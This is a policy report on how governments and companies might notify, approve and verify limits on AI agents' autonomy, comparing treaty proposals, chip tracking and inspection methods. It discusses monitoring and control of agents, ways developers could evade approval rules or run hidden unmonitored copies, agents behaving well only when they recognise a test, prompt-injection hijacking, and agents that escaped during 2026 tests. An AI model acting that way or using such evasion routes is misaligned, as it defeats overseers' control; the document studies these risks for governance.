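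Campaigners asked governments for an international moratorium on releasing gene drives in 2018, but that year's talks stopped short of a formal one. The protocol's parties later chose to develop voluntary guidance on assessing each case, which the CBD Secretariat's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024) presented to them. Third World Network objects that an expert connected with a gene-drive project had a leading role in early drafting of the mosquito section. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Pacific island states asked in August 2026 for more guidance on new technologies that are close to use. Even for an organism that may spread by itself, governments had agreed on guidance for assessing it but not on a rule requiring consent from every country in its path.

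Gene drives are easier to govern than AI agents in one respect. A mosquito species lives in particular places, so a government can work out which few neighbours a release might affect and seek their agreement. An agent on the open internet has no such geographic limit. But a developer can shut down an agent it hosts, while nobody can recall a gene drive that has spread through a wild population.

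Published weights have both disadvantages. Somebody still has to download and run them, which slows their spread and gives national laws against misuse some effect. But a country that objects to a highly autonomous system released this way would need a say before the developer published it, because the files could already be on computers around the world by the time the country's own consent procedure began.

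## Which international approval or notification schemes have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several schemes that would require AI developers or governments to notify others of their decisions or get approval for them. One would require a government to inform its own legislature, while the strictest would let American and Chinese inspectors block training runs. Most would regulate how developers train new models, and few cover the later decision to let an existing agent work autonomously.

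### Rules that leave the decision at home

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and Western countries to discuss catastrophic risks. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create another system of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. The other red lines concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, and misleading developers or regulators about any of these.

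The line on self-improvement limits autonomy directly, but it does not specify who must approve an improvement, so an engineer at the company could do it without any other country knowing. It is also unclear what the approval must cover. Anthropic's staff already use coding agents, and a classifier checks each step the agents take. If such an agent rewrote part of the software that trains the next model, the company could argue that a person approved the improvement by assigning the task. Under a stricter interpretation, a person would have to approve the change itself.

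The statement has no legal force. To enforce the red lines, IDAIS wants governments to register the most advanced models and training runs and to adopt matching safety rules. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. That threat would put more pressure on countries that depend on AI exports than on the United States or China, whose companies have large markets at home.

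A government can also start a notification scheme by itself. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that a government notify a committee of legislators within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one. The notice would describe the targets and the foreseeable damage to others, and confirm that officials had considered whether the harm was proportionate. The committee could not stop the operation, but it could question the officials' technical staff in private. This would make deception harder, because several people would struggle to keep up a false story under questioning, even if it was easy to write in a notice.

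American law already sets a similar deadline for some other operations. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to capture a particular person, but it can report offensive cyber operations in a quarterly briefing. Many other legislatures would first have to change their rules, because the laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude ongoing operations. Among the oversight bodies the paper examines in six countries, only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence law. Canada's law is a possible compromise. A minister there can withhold an ongoing operation from review, but must give reasons, and the restriction ends with the operation.

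The scheme can operate without foreign governments' cooperation, but all they gain from it is whatever they can learn from a redacted public summary. It would not have covered any of the companies' testing incidents of 2026.

### Permission to train

Most other proposals start from the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a regulator can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test.

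Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could grow out of existing rules. The first is national regulation. Companies would notify their government before training a model with more than about 10^26 FLOP. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission. Regulators could also block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

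The second institution, an International AI Agency, would set common standards and check that countries followed them. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. The fourth, a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, would carry out frontier training itself.

Cutting off access to chips is a powerful sanction because few companies can supply them. Belfield reports that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has at least six manufacturers. But a Chinese official might see the Secure Chips Agreement as the existing American export controls under another name, especially after the United States tightened them in November. China would be more likely to accept the sanction if it had a real part in deciding who lost access.

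The burden on companies also looks heavier than it did in 2024. Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year. A new model now takes the lead about every seven weeks, so a regulator that needed months to approve each training run would soon have a backlog.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which public AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set a computation threshold and examine models above it at intervals during development. Developers would have to give the institutes access to a model's inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would cover both civilian and military models and would need both the United States and China to join.

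Foreign governments might have less influence under this treaty than its wording suggests. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. Other institutes would then have to accept the results. This would protect commercial and military secrets, but a country that distrusts the developer state's testers would gain little.

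The institutes also lack a reliable test for safety, and Britain's institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty's effect would therefore depend heavily on how much evidence the institutes demanded, and from whom. They might have to pause every model above the threshold if the treaty required proof of safety, but might pause none until something went badly wrong if it required proof of danger.

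Critics also object that treaties take too long to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers prefer voluntary standards and cooperation between existing bodies, because the United States, China and the EU have such different policies. The objection about time applies much more to approval than to notification, as the quick adoption of the nuclear accident convention suggests. The American and Chinese governments likewise have an incident channel but no agreement on approvals.

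### Licences, a joint laboratory and a ban

A framework convention is meant to speed up negotiation by settling goals and institutions first and leaving detailed duties to later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early protocol on catastrophic risks that sorts AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could grant under shared standards. Only an international laboratory could develop and run systems in the third tier. Nobody could develop those in the fourth until researchers had found adequate safeguards.

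A scientific commission would assess the risk and a political council would set the limits. Where experts disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. Suppose three teams put an agent's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. If all three estimates are reasonable, the council would have to act on the figure of one in 100. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for better measurement, but it also gives one pessimistic team a lot of influence.

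The protocol covers both the training and the use of AI systems, so a government could apply it to an existing model that had just received more autonomy. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not explicitly discuss that case, and they set no deadline for a decision.

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

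Under this draft, nobody in the coalition could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of Belfield's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors both approved it on site, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A technical body would monitor the run and could pause it. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips in one cluster, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored sites. The draft also restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build.

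A state that faced an inquiry about a possible violation would have five days to respond. If the violation was confirmed, the state might have to give up hardware or face sanctions. As a last resort, other states could attack the facility involved by cyber or military means. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

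Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful technology and America's technological lead, could expose secrets through inspections, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because even a 10% chance of extinction would be far higher than the risks governments tolerate elsewhere. That reasoning is strong if the chance is roughly 10% and the halt would remove most of it. A government that puts the chance at one in 10,000, or expects someone outside the coalition to build superintelligence anyway, could reasonably refuse.

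The sovereignty objection is most serious for this draft. A foreign inspector could stop research that affects a country's growth, health care and defence, and its government answers to its own voters for all three. People in other countries can reply that their governments had no say in the risk. States have accepted intrusive inspection before, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when they feared the danger enough.

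Another problem is that some schemes would concentrate power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide the work among five bodies, including one to settle disputes, but their laboratory would still have AI systems that nobody else was allowed to build. MIRI's draft gives power to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council would decide unanimously, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced with many contributors from Chinese institutions and companies, calls instead for a system centred on the United Nations. That would spread authority more widely, but a body that needs every member's agreement can take years to reach even minor decisions, as the weapons talks show.

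| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | An AI system could copy or improve itself | Unspecified people approve; an international audit checks national rules | None | The country loses market access if its rules fall short |
| 72-hour notice | A government authorises an offensive autonomous cyber system | That government | 72 hours after authorisation | Nobody can refuse |
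| Belfield's institutions | Training above about 10^26 FLOP, then release | National regulators under common standards | Before training and before release | The company cannot proceed and may lose access to chips |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a threshold the institutes set | AI safety institutes | At intervals during development | The state must ensure a pause |
| Framework convention | Assessed global risk | A council, with national licensing for manageable risks | None | The system is restricted to the joint laboratory or banned |
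| MIRI draft | Training above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Before training | The run cannot start, and violators face sanctions or force |

### Letting an agent run for a week

A scheme that applies only to training would not stop an American company from letting its software agent run for a week without approvals, with customers' administrator passwords and open internet access. If the agent used a model that had been on sale for months, the company would not be training anything. Even MIRI's draft, the strictest of all, generally lets people keep using existing models.

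A notification scheme for autonomy could adapt the 72-hour rule and send the notice abroad. The company should notify its government at least 72 hours before the new setting takes effect, and the government should pass the notice on at once. If the agent started as soon as the company authorised it, a notice 72 hours later would arrive when three of the seven days had passed.

The notice could describe the agent's tools, explain how to recognise its traffic and give a contact who can stop it at any hour. An Australian agency that found strange activity on a server would then know whom to call. Other governments could object or ask for changes, but the company could go ahead on the fourth day regardless. One notice should cover the product, since separate notices for every customer would soon be too many for officials to read.

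Under joint approval, the company would have to wait for a decision. If governments adapted MIRI's training-run rule to agents, an American and a Chinese inspector would both examine the agent's test results and its emergency stop. If either refused, the company would have to keep the existing approvals. It might then try to evade the rule by having an employee click "continue" every morning, so that the agent never ran for a full week without approval. The rule would therefore need to specify what the employee must check.

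A Chinese inspector might also refuse to approve an American agent because a Chinese company was six months from selling a similar one, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese product. Governments could discourage such vetoes by requiring each refusal to identify a risk of cross-border harm and to apply equally to the refusing country's own companies. China could then block week-long runs only if its own companies gave them up too. A country whose companies were far behind would still lose little by refusing, so the agreement would also need independent testers and a deadline after which unexplained refusals lapsed.

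Joint approval could also prevent governments from learning what works. An international committee that trusted only human approval might have blocked Anthropic's switch to an automated classifier, which by the company's own figures made its agent safer. If countries choose different rules, they can compare the results and may find mistakes that would go unnoticed under a single rule. Sealed trials with a few copies of the agent would provide some of this knowledge, but would not show how it behaves among millions of real users.

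A rough calculation with invented figures shows when the delay might be worthwhile. Suppose a notice costs the company 0.1 and halves the expected harm abroad, while joint approval costs 5 and removes 90% of it. If the expected harm is 1, the total loss is 0.6 with notification, 5.1 with joint approval and 1 with neither. If the expected harm is 100, the totals are 50.1, 15 and 100. Joint approval gives the lower total once the expected harm exceeds about 12. An ordinary coding agent probably falls well below that threshold, but a week of unsupervised research on a more capable successor might exceed it.

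### Withholding a key

To prevent developers from ignoring a refusal, some researchers have proposed that countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any country could then halt development by withholding its key. In principle, large clusters of chips might need a new digital authorisation from every signatory each month. If one signatory did not send one, the clusters would stop when the previous authorisation expired.

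Such an arrangement would enforce an agreement without sanctions or air strikes, but it would also give each country leverage over the others' economies. A government could withhold its key during a tariff dispute, for example. The signatories could reduce this danger by agreeing that a shutdown would require several countries to withhold their keys, but then no country could stop a reckless rival alone. They could also limit the keys to clusters used for training, so that a dispute would not shut down hospitals' AI systems.

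Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls shared keys the more favourable scenario but assumes that signatories will not have them. Without them, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even with working keys, a halt would be a crude way to govern autonomy, because authorising a cluster does not control whether the agents running on it have to ask for approval.

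### When should the limits be relaxed?

A country is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit might end. Finke examines this question for an agreement between China and the members of NATO that would cap training computation. The parties would raise the cap in steps, each only after a "relaxation condition" had been met. Raising it far enough would in effect end the agreement.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement has achieved its purpose and should end. Finke reviews agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and finds none that specifies this. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and other states still dispute whether North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

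Finke grades seven possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks a real fall in risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how clearly signatories can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means letting states back out if they change their minds, and precedent means that the condition has succeeded in earlier agreements. For this scenario, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

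| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
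| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If an agreement had no condition for relaxing its limits, the signatories could still end it by unanimous consent, but a single state could then keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. A fixed end date would avoid this and be simple to check, but the limits would end whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last year preparing for a burst of development.

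Developers already cite agents' records to justify giving them more freedom, but Finke considers an absence of incidents weak evidence for granting autonomy, because systems that behave well under limits may not do so without them. Somebody who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an incident deliberately.

The high grade for verifiability looks too generous. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, so a month with few reported incidents may only mean that nobody has looked. Counts also differ by source. Finke cites a database with 370 incidents in 2025, while the World Internet Conference report, using another monitor, gives more than 7,900 for 2024. The two probably cover different kinds of event. Governments would have to agree on what to count before they could agree that the number was low enough.

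A global AI project could reduce the pressure to race, but it would need unusual cooperation and might become powerful relative to any single member. If the agreement could not end until a certain state joined the project, that state could prolong the limits by staying out.

Progress in preparedness gets the highest grade for accuracy. It includes AI safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. An expert council could judge whether there had been enough progress, perhaps by estimating the risk of extinction with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council and resent being bound by its opinion.

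Approval schemes could instead require developers to pass specific technical tests, but a pass could be misleading. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Because nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the limits, Finke recommends applying them for five years while a new organisation works out those conditions. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and would take effect only if the parties agreed to them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

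Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures they needed. That convention did not limit emissions, but Finke would apply the AI limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could be free of the limits by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. That precedent is doubtful, since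 the treaty let a signatory end it on two years' notice, and Japan did so.

The proposal sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but its effect depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If the limits lapse after five years unless everyone agrees to extend them, the state most eager to race can refuse every proposal and wait. If they continue until everyone agrees to relax them, a state that is behind can refuse to hold back the leader. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would weaken both kinds of veto. The signatories would then have to choose this group before anyone knew which side would want the limits to continue.

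Limits on autonomy might be easier to relax than a cap on training computation, because governments could change one setting at a time. They could let agents work unattended for a day, then for a week, while still requiring a person to approve deletions and payments. If longer runs caused problems, developers could restore the shorter limit on every agent they host, whereas restoring a computation cap would not make models already trained above it less capable.

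## Could a rival's human oversight be verified?

Governments could adjust limits on autonomy one setting at a time, but a developer could break those limits just as easily. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, and inspectors can count chips and measure power. But a developer can remove an agent's approval step just by changing a setting. The agent then runs on the same chips as before, and the developer can switch the approval back on before the next inspection.

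Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, think it would be much easier for inspectors to establish that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. Their draft therefore concentrates on training, and they expect controls on running models to require more invasive checks.

### What an outsider would have to see

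Suppose the United States and China promised each other that their companies' agents would need a person's approval before entering another organisation's systems. To check that a company was keeping the promise, a foreign inspector would need evidence of four things:

- permissions, meaning the settings actually in force on the running agents, which may differ from the written policy;
- approval records, which show who approved each action and when, with some proof that a script did not generate the approvals;
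- monitoring coverage, meaning how much of the agents' activity the company records and how much of that anyone reads;
- time to judge, meaning how many requests each approver handled and how long each one took.

Even an honest record of approvals does not prove that anyone thought about the commands before approving them. Inspectors could test the approvers by planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Of 50 planted commands, an attentive team that caught 90% would stop about 45, while people as careless as Anthropic's testers would stop about seven. The inspectors would have to keep the test date secret, because a company that knew it could put its best people on that shift.

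This evidence covers only the agents that inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets two conditions for checking how a model is used: inspectors must know of every running copy, and the intended oversight must apply to each one. If even one hidden copy ran without approvals, perfect records on all the others would not show that the rival was maintaining human oversight.

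### What the main methods reveal

Scher and Thiergart reviewed dozens of methods and estimated when each could be ready. They assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. The table gives their November 2024 estimates for the main methods.

| Method | What it reveals about training | What it reveals about autonomy | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
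| Chip tracking | Who has enough chips for a large run | Only where agents could run | Registers within a year; secure location reports from chips in two years or more | Location and size of computing sites |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Little, unless inspectors can read the software | Technically possible now | Hardware, and perhaps code or military work |
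| Workload monitoring | Whether the chips had time for a banned run | Whether a declared automated check ran | Mostly needs years of research | Code, training data and model weights |
| Interviews | Whether staff know of a hidden project | Whether approvers really judge requests | Within a year | Whatever staff know |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that managers conceal | Whether managers switched off a safeguard | Within a year | Whatever staff know |

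Chip tracking is feasible because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, countries would register every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress towards making such mechanisms secure.

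They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult. According to Scher and Thiergart, a site with 5,000 chips draws only about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. A state might spread one banned training run across 20 such sites. Running a few agents without supervision would take far fewer chips, so a tracking system good enough for a treaty on training could miss those agents.

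Inspectors inside a data centre can count a sample of the chips, install cameras and check the cables. The cables matter because training sends far more data between groups of chips than answering text requests does. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model, Scher and Thiergart calculated that each group of 128 chips would exchange about 131 gigabytes a second during training but only 85 kilobytes a second when answering requests. A site with slow enough connections could therefore run existing models but not efficiently train new ones. The limit they suggest would slow training about a hundredfold even if better methods cut the traffic it needs 10,000-fold.

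However, slow cables would not restrain an agent's autonomy, because an agent that asks for permission exchanges almost the same amount of text as one that doesn't.

Workload monitoring compares the computing an operator declares with the computing its chips could have done. Suppose a site runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and accept the operator's account of 700,000 of those hours. The remaining 20,000 are too few for a banned training run that needs 100,000, but they could keep an eight-chip machine running agents non-stop for more than three months. The inspectors would also need a place to rerun the work where neither government could spy on it, and the United States and China have no such site.

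Interviews and whistleblowers provide the best evidence about autonomy, because engineers know whether an approval step is real. Engineers can also report whether a rival is keeping loosely worded promises, which no instrument could measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Their draft would also place American and Chinese auditors inside some research organisations.

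An engineer who exposes a secret government programme may go to prison, so Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing asylum and creating reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Honest staff may also fail to understand what they have seen, as happened at OpenAI before it discovered the Hugging Face breach. As companies hand more work to AI agents, fewer people will see enough of it to report anything.

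### Is a program easier to check than a person?

Inspectors can re-run a program on old data and see whether it gives the same result, which they cannot do with a person's judgement. If a treaty required an automated classifier to check each of an agent's actions, a developer could declare the classifier's decisions and let inspectors re-run the classifier on a random sample of the actions in a secure data centre. If the developer had skipped the check on 1% of the declared actions, a sample of 300 would include at least one skipped action about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If it had skipped only one action in 100,000, that chance would fall to about 0.3%.

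Checking a calculation by repeating it works only if the repeat gives a matching answer, and AI models can respond slightly differently to identical requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control that variation. It also discusses searching chips for hidden back doors that one side could use to falsify the results.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. It can produce a signed fingerprint of the model and the software around it. If that software includes the approval step, a matching fingerprint would show that nobody had removed it. In 2024 the version on Nvidia's main AI chip worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. The fingerprint also would not show whether a person or a script had answered an approval request.

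These methods create a problem for a treaty that requires human approval, because an automated classifier like Anthropic's may be both safer than human approvers and easier for outsiders to verify. Governments that want a treaty they can verify may therefore have to accept automated approval for ordinary work. They would still want people to make the most serious decisions, where verification is weakest.

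AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. Two governments could jointly build one that reads a company's approval records and reports to the foreign side only whether the company kept its promise. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this might take one to four years. Both governments would have to trust the system, and people can still trick current models into ignoring their instructions.

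A treaty could also require developers to follow an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular use. A safety case for answering customers' questions would not cover a week of unsupervised research, so a developer that wanted to loosen oversight would need a new one. The safety case would give inspectors a specific list of safeguards to look for. But if it relied on monitoring, inspectors would still have to find every copy of the agent and confirm that it was being monitored.

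### Agents that refuse to break treaties

A legal article, *Treaty-Following AI*, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. A government's agent would obey orders unless they required it to break a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for relevant provisions, consider their plausible meanings and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance exceeded a level set by the treaty or its arbitrators. For example, an agent told to map a foreign hospital's computer network might find that the treaty forbids entering hospital systems and offer to study public documents instead.

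Such agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have sunk arms control agreements before because they expose secrets. They would also address the new danger that an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judges that doing so would help its government. Other countries could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and might assume that it had.

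AI systems are becoming better at legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition. The judges gave the submissions average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than their organisation. But an agent's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested models on customary international law, the models described the correct method but then relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits, instead of following it.

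An agent might also follow the treaty only when it recognises a test, and an attacker could hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. The article acknowledges all of these weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar idea, in which countries train their models not to help violate treaties. They guess that a reliable version could take from one to a hundred years to develop.

The proposal for treaty-following agents would do far more to help a government keep its own agents within the law than to reassure a rival. Even if the agents followed treaties perfectly and both governments published their agents' instructions, each would have to prove that its agents were running with those instructions and would keep doing so. A government could also give the forbidden task to an agent in a department that the treaty did not cover. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy, so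 it would not have applied to the companies' own tests in 2026.

### Weapons that can switch modes

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same body, camera, radio and processor as one that attacks by itself, and differ only in its software. Even if an inspector saw the drone wait for approval, the army could load a different program the next day. Some drones may carry both programs in case jamming cuts the link to the operator.

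A treaty could ban the hardware that makes drones autonomous, but the processor that recognises a target may also help the drone avoid trees. A missing radio link would be visible and would show that nobody could approve the drone's actions after launch, but having a link proves only that an operator could have taken part.

The pace of an attack can sometimes show that humans did not judge each target. If 1,000 drones each strike a separate vehicle within a minute and the unit has 20 operators, each operator would have had to approve 50 strikes in that minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. Nobody could judge targets at that rate. But an outside observer would need to know the number of operators, and a slower attack could have happened with or without human judgment.

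Armies could keep a sealed record of every strike and give an international body a digital fingerprint of it that day. If somebody later disputed a strike, investigators could open the record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. A partial precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, under which each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Combat records would expose much more, including how a weapon recognises its targets and how an enemy might deceive it. An army could also lose an embarrassing record or never make one.

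The understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that people should be involved in military decisions, therefore depends almost entirely on trust. Each government would probably discover a violation by the other only through spies, defectors or a captured weapon whose software still worked.

### Pathogens and plutonium

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, shows the risk of a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret germ weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets.

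Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, but it did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. A stronger model agreement, introduced in 1997, lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a site.

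The physical materials explain much of the contrast. Plutonium is scarce and comes from large plants, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample in the same equipment that makes vaccines. Training a frontier model is more like making plutonium, because it takes large amounts of scarce equipment. Loosening an agent's oversight is more like growing a pathogen, because the equipment is legitimate and what matters is how people use it.

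In one respect, the nuclear comparison also makes AI verification look too easy. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover the two leading powers. START I, which involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, is a better model for rivals. The United States and China have never had a comparable agreement with each other.

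The Biological Weapons Convention has some value even without inspectors. No government openly defends germ weapons, and the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which made it harder to run. A promise of human oversight might similarly discourage a government from boasting about unsupervised agents. The effect would be weaker, though, because many people are disgusted by germ weapons and few feel that way about an unsupervised coding agent.

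### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can no longer know of every running copy or rely on the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safeguards while adapting a model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

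Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, so their draft would restrict only large modifications to them. A government might find the cluster of chips that a very large model still needs, but it could not realistically monitor every computer capable of running a small one.

An agreement therefore has little time to work. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Its 2026 estimate is about four months. Suppose the United States and China agreed in January to keep strict oversight of agents with a new ability to attack networks. By about May, people outside the agreement might be able to download a comparable model and run it without oversight. The lag could be longer for agents that work alone for days, because their performance also depends on the developer's unpublished software.

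Four months is still useful if companies spend it repairing the flaws that such agents could exploit. Getting more time would require the agreement to cover the publication of weights as well as oversight. That would hurt researchers and businesses in poorer countries, who rely on open models. Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough. Publication also helps verification, because a rival government can download the model and test its abilities without sending an inspector. But the government can't learn from these tests how the publishing country supervises its own copies.

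### What governments could check today

| Commitment | Could a rival check it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notify others before publishing weights | Now | Publication is visible to everyone |
| Require approval by default in a product on sale | Now | Any customer can try the product |
| Answer the incident channel at any hour | Now | Test calls |
| Declare large chip clusters | Now, with physical access | Registers, inspections and intelligence |
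| Keep systems under test physically disconnected from the internet | Now, with physical access | Examination of cables and radio equipment |
| Train nothing above an agreed size | Partly now, better after more research | Workload checks, with unverified chips switched off |
| Run an agreed classifier on every agent action | After more research | Repeated samples and secure chips |
| Keep every copy of a model at known sites | After more research | Strong security around the weights |
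| Have people weigh each approval carefully | Mostly on trust | Planted tests and interviews |
| Run no unsupervised research agents inside a company | Mostly on trust | Interviews and whistleblowers |
| Involve people in every military decision | On trust | Spies, defectors and captured weapons |

A government could immediately notice that a rival had broken a promise not to publish weights, but it could not reverse the publication. The limit on training could begin before the research is complete because the draft superintelligence agreement requires countries to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, but its owner loses any income it might have produced.

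Negotiators of earlier treaties sometimes left out activities they could not verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. An AI agreement could likewise start by covering publication, product defaults and test sites, and leave most internal use for later. At first, it would therefore omit the unsupervised research on successor models that worries many experts most.

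Negotiators can also reword some promises so that inspectors have something physical to examine. A promise that test agents are under human control is about software and people's behaviour. Developers could instead promise that the test site has no connection to the internet, which is about cables and radios and addresses the way agents escaped in 2026. They would have to pay for separate test sites and declare any test that needed internet access, as AISI's did. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden transmitters, but a company that wanted to cheat between visits would have to install equipment in view of the cameras.

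## Can AI companies hold one another to common limits?

AI companies could promise one another to keep people in control long before governments agree on a treaty. But if one company holds back, its rivals may carry on, as rival states may. Unlike states, companies in the same country have a government that could bind them all. However, competition law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to mutual restraint, which states are free to do.

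### Anthropic's conditional promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic made a promise that did not depend on what other companies did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

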